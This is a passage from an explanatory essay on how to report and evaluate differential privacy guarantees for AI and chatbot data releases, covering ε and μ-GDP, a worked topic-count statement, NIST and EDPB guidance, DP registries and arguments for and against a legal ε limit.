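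For some algorithms, ε remains the better figure. An algorithm with a pure guarantee of ε also satisfies μ-GDP with

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1))

At ε = 0.40 this gives μ = 0.50. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the pure guarantee limits the true positive rate to 0.015%, whereas μ = 0.50 allows 0.06%. A publisher who uses Laplace noise should therefore report ε. So should a developer who adds noise to 200 benchmark scores and names only the best model, because nobody has found a general formula for the trade-off curve of such algorithms. If μ fits badly, Gomez and colleagues recommend publishing the tightest guarantee available with the usual ε and δ.

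A disclosure that reports μ should also state the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps, so that readers can check the figure. Gomez and colleagues' text gives μ = 1.57 for an image classifier with 81.4% accuracy, but one of their tables gives 1.3 for what appears to be the same model. These values limit membership advantage to 57 and 48 points respectively. They also published the settings, and a rough calculation from those supports 1.57.

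### A statement for the topic counts

Suppose the chatbot's developer publishes how many of its 100,000 users asked about each of 200 topics. It drew up the list of topics without looking at the logs, and each user counts towards at most three. With Gaussian noise, its statement could look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Privacy unit | One user account, with all its conversations |
| Neighbouring datasets | Add/remove one account |
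| Noise | Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 7, on every count, including zeros |
| Guarantee | μ = 0.25 (ε = 0.92 at δ = 10⁻⁵) |
| Adversary | Any reader of the table, even one who knows every other account's records; not a thief who copies the logs |
| Baseline | The worst case |
| Highest average gain in guessing | 10 points for whether someone used the chatbot, 14 for which topics they raised |
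| Other releases | One earlier table about the same users, with the same noise; the two together have μ = 0.35 and allow gains of 14 and 20 points |
| Accuracy loss | Average error of 5.6 users per count, which is 0.1% of a count of 5,000 and 28% of a count of 20; 95% of errors are below 14 users |
| Code | Program and settings public |
| Audit | 10,000 runs on each of two invented neighbouring datasets showed that μ is at least 0.21 |

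A reader can check most of these figures. Removing a user changes up to three counts by 1, so μ is √3/7, or 0.25. Replacing a user can change six counts, so μ is √6/7, or 0.35, and the gain is 14 points.

A less careful developer could count conversations instead, set no cap per user, and add Laplace noise with an average error of 7.5. It could then publish this statement and defend every sentence of it: "We use differential privacy with a strict ε of 0.4. An attacker's chance of learning that someone used our chatbot rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. Our counts are accurate to within 1% on average, and an audit found no leakage."

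A reviewer should first ask for the average error in plain numbers. For Laplace noise, multiplying the average error by ε gives the largest change the noise is designed to hide. Here the average error is 7.5 and ε is 0.4, so that change is 3. A user with 20 conversations on three topics each can change the table by 60, so the guarantee must cover only a single conversation. For all 20 of that user's conversations together, ε is 20 × 0.4 = 8, and the worst-case guessing advantage A is 96 points.

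The claimed gain of less than 0.01 percentage points also implies a low baseline. At ε = 0.4, the worst-case gain across all baselines is 10 points, so the claim can be true only for attackers whose initial chance of guessing correctly is below about 1 in 5,000.

The reviewer should then look for other releases. If the developer publishes such a table every month, each conversation appears in only one of them, and ε = 0.4 per conversation remains correct all year. But for someone who has 20 conversations every month, the total ε reaches 96 over the year. A claim of "no leakage" means little unless the developer describes the attack used to test it and the number of trials.

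### What official texts require

Four official texts are relevant to the developer's releases, one from the United States and three from the European Union. None sets a maximum ε or any other numerical limit on what an attacker may learn.

The American text is NIST's guidelines on evaluating DP claims, which are not legally binding. In their draft, Near and Darais arrange what a reviewer has to examine as a pyramid, with the parameters and privacy unit at the top, the algorithms and their correctness in the middle, and security, data access and data collection at the bottom. A weakness in any layer can undermine the ones above it.

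NIST's guidelines also ask publishers to report the original parameters along with any converted ε. In one of their examples, the same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. When NIST released the final version in March 2025, Gary Howarth, a scientist there, said there was "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

Guessing advantage fits the draft's method for judging a privacy unit. The reviewer describes a possible harm as two situations that an adversary wants to tell apart, and checks whether the corresponding datasets are neighbours. For example, the adversary may want to know whether a customer bought fewer than 30 lattes from a coffee stand or more than 200. If the unit is one purchase, the datasets are not neighbours, and the stated ε does not directly limit what the adversary can learn. If the unit is one customer, they are neighbours,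 and A shows how much the release can help the adversary tell the two situations apart.

In the European Union, the main legal question is whether a release is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, addressed AI models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). *EDPB Publishes Opinion on Processing of Personal Data*, by the law firm Hunton, explains that a model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone can extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model and the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not, are both "insignificant".

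Fox Rothschild's *How Anonymous Is Your AI Model* (2024) summarises the evidence that the EDPB considers relevant, including the choice of training data, privacy techniques such as DP, and tests against known attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction.

A bound on guessing advantage could support a claim under the opinion, because a limit on what can be learned from the model's parameters also applies to its answers. But the bound has to cover all of a person's data. VaultGemma's guarantee covers only one sequence, and the model still reproduced passages that probably appeared in many sequences. A developer that trained without DP can offer only the results of attack tests, which don't set an upper limit on leakage.

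The closest match to guessing advantage is in the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (7 July 2026). According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the consultation was to run until 30 October, with a final version to follow. Under the draft, data are anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person. Data that fail any of these three criteria need further analysis.

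An inference does not count against a release if it follows from facts about the population at large. To test this, a publisher can compare the release with a version made without the person's records, the same comparison DP is based on. A footnote adds that, for an inference to count, the release should lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, one that someone could act on. Guessing advantage measures this change in belief, but the EDPB does not define how many points are significant, so publishers cannot tell from the draft whether the topic table's 10 points would pass.

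A publisher who wants to use A as evidence under the draft would have to meet several conditions:

- The comparison removes all data relating to the person. For Anna, that includes what her mother told the chatbot about her, which a guarantee for Anna's account does not cover.
- The likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. A worst-case bound can show this, but an average over people cannot.
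- An attack counts as effective if its result is reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently. A rise from 85% to 95% may matter more than one from 45% to 55%, so the publisher should also report the probability after the release.
- The possible attackers include partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours, and the EDPB warns against assuming that they lack a motive. Population prevalence is therefore rarely a safe baseline.

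The draft also lets publishers take a simplified approach that ignores differences in what attackers know and can do. This approach is stricter than the law requires, and worst-case A suits it. Publishers can instead assess each likely recipient separately, in which case a specific baseline is appropriate if they can justify it. The EDPB expects re-identification to become easier over time and recommends periodic reassessment, but a DP bound does not weaken when attackers get better methods or more data.

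The fourth text, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), aims to make training data more transparent. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The summary lists the main datasets and many of the websites used, gives the amount of data in three very broad ranges, and includes minimal information about data from users. If the chatbot's developer modifies the existing model enough to become its provider, the developer's summary has to cover only the data used for the modification.

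The template does not require the developer to state ε, μ or a privacy unit. It contains no privacy test, so the developer cannot use guessing advantage as evidence under it. Anna could learn from the summary that the developer trained on users' conversations, but not how much the model might reveal about hers. The developer may choose to add this information.

### Public registries of ε

In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" in which organisations would record how they use DP. Damien Desfontaines began *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* as a substitute until a proper registry existed. His main list includes only projects that have published their parameters and privacy unit.

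A registry of differential privacy deployments is now online at OpenDP, and anyone can search it. *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (OpenDP, 2025) announced it and reported that NIST had proposed to host it. NIST's plan, *A community-driven differential privacy deployment registry* (Altman, Ayalde Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), covers the information to collect and the rules for reviewing entries. The public could comment on NIST's draft until December 2025. *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, February 2026) presented the project's goals.

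Altman and colleagues hope it will help practitioners agree on good practice, give companies a reason to publish their choices, and let regulators compare a new deployment with existing ones. But OpenDP's *Deployments Registry* sorts entries into tiers by how much detail they disclose, not by how well they protect people, so a deployment with ε = 20 could rank above one with ε = 1. A regulator who treats the typical ε as acceptable would also make companies' past choices the standard, even though many companies chose values that permit near-certain guesses.

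### Whether the law should fix a limit

A legal limit would give people minimum protection that does not depend on each publisher's judgment. Pathiraja and Reiter note that there is no standard way to set ε, and under a standard of "insignificant", publishers and regulators are left to argue over every release. A numerical limit would also be easier to enforce and certify. Near and Darais hope their guidelines will lead to a standard that prescribes parameter settings, so that people who don't understand DP can rely on a certificate.

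There is also a mathematical reason to cap ε, since the factor by which a release can change the odds grows exponentially with ε. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* quotes Dwork and colleagues' warning that sound reasoning about DP "becomes unsound when ε is large".

The experts Dibia and colleagues interviewed agreed that the right ε depends on the data and the purpose. This is one argument against a limit, because any single limit would be too strict for some statistics, such as those on small groups, and too lax for others. Publishers might also treat a limit as a target and use the whole budget when a smaller ε would be accurate enough.

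Cyffers argues that publishers should not pursue a small ε if doing so requires people to trust them more. With local DP, the developer never holds the raw data, but useful results may need a large ε. Under a strict limit on ε, the developer might instead collect the raw conversations and add the noise itself. The published ε would fall, but a thief or a dishonest employee could copy the conversations. Cyffers therefore wants more scrutiny of the neighbour definition, and of what counts as an algorithm's output, than of the value of ε.

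A limit on ε can also allow the riskier of two releases and forbid the safer one. A limit of 0.5 would forbid the topic table, which has an ε of 0.92 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and a highest membership advantage of 10 points. It would allow a coin-flip survey at ε = 0.5, which has a membership advantage of 24 points. Membership advantage ranks the two correctly, but a limit on it, unlike a limit on μ, could still permit an algorithm that occasionally publishes someone's full record.

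The law would also have to define the privacy unit. Otherwise a developer could meet any limit by switching the unit from users to conversations. Once the law fixes the unit and the measure, regulators could set a high general ceiling, and lower ceilings for data such as medical records. A publisher that exceeded the ceiling for its data could not cite differential privacy as evidence of anonymity. Regulators would still have to judge how much harm is acceptable when they choose the ceilings.
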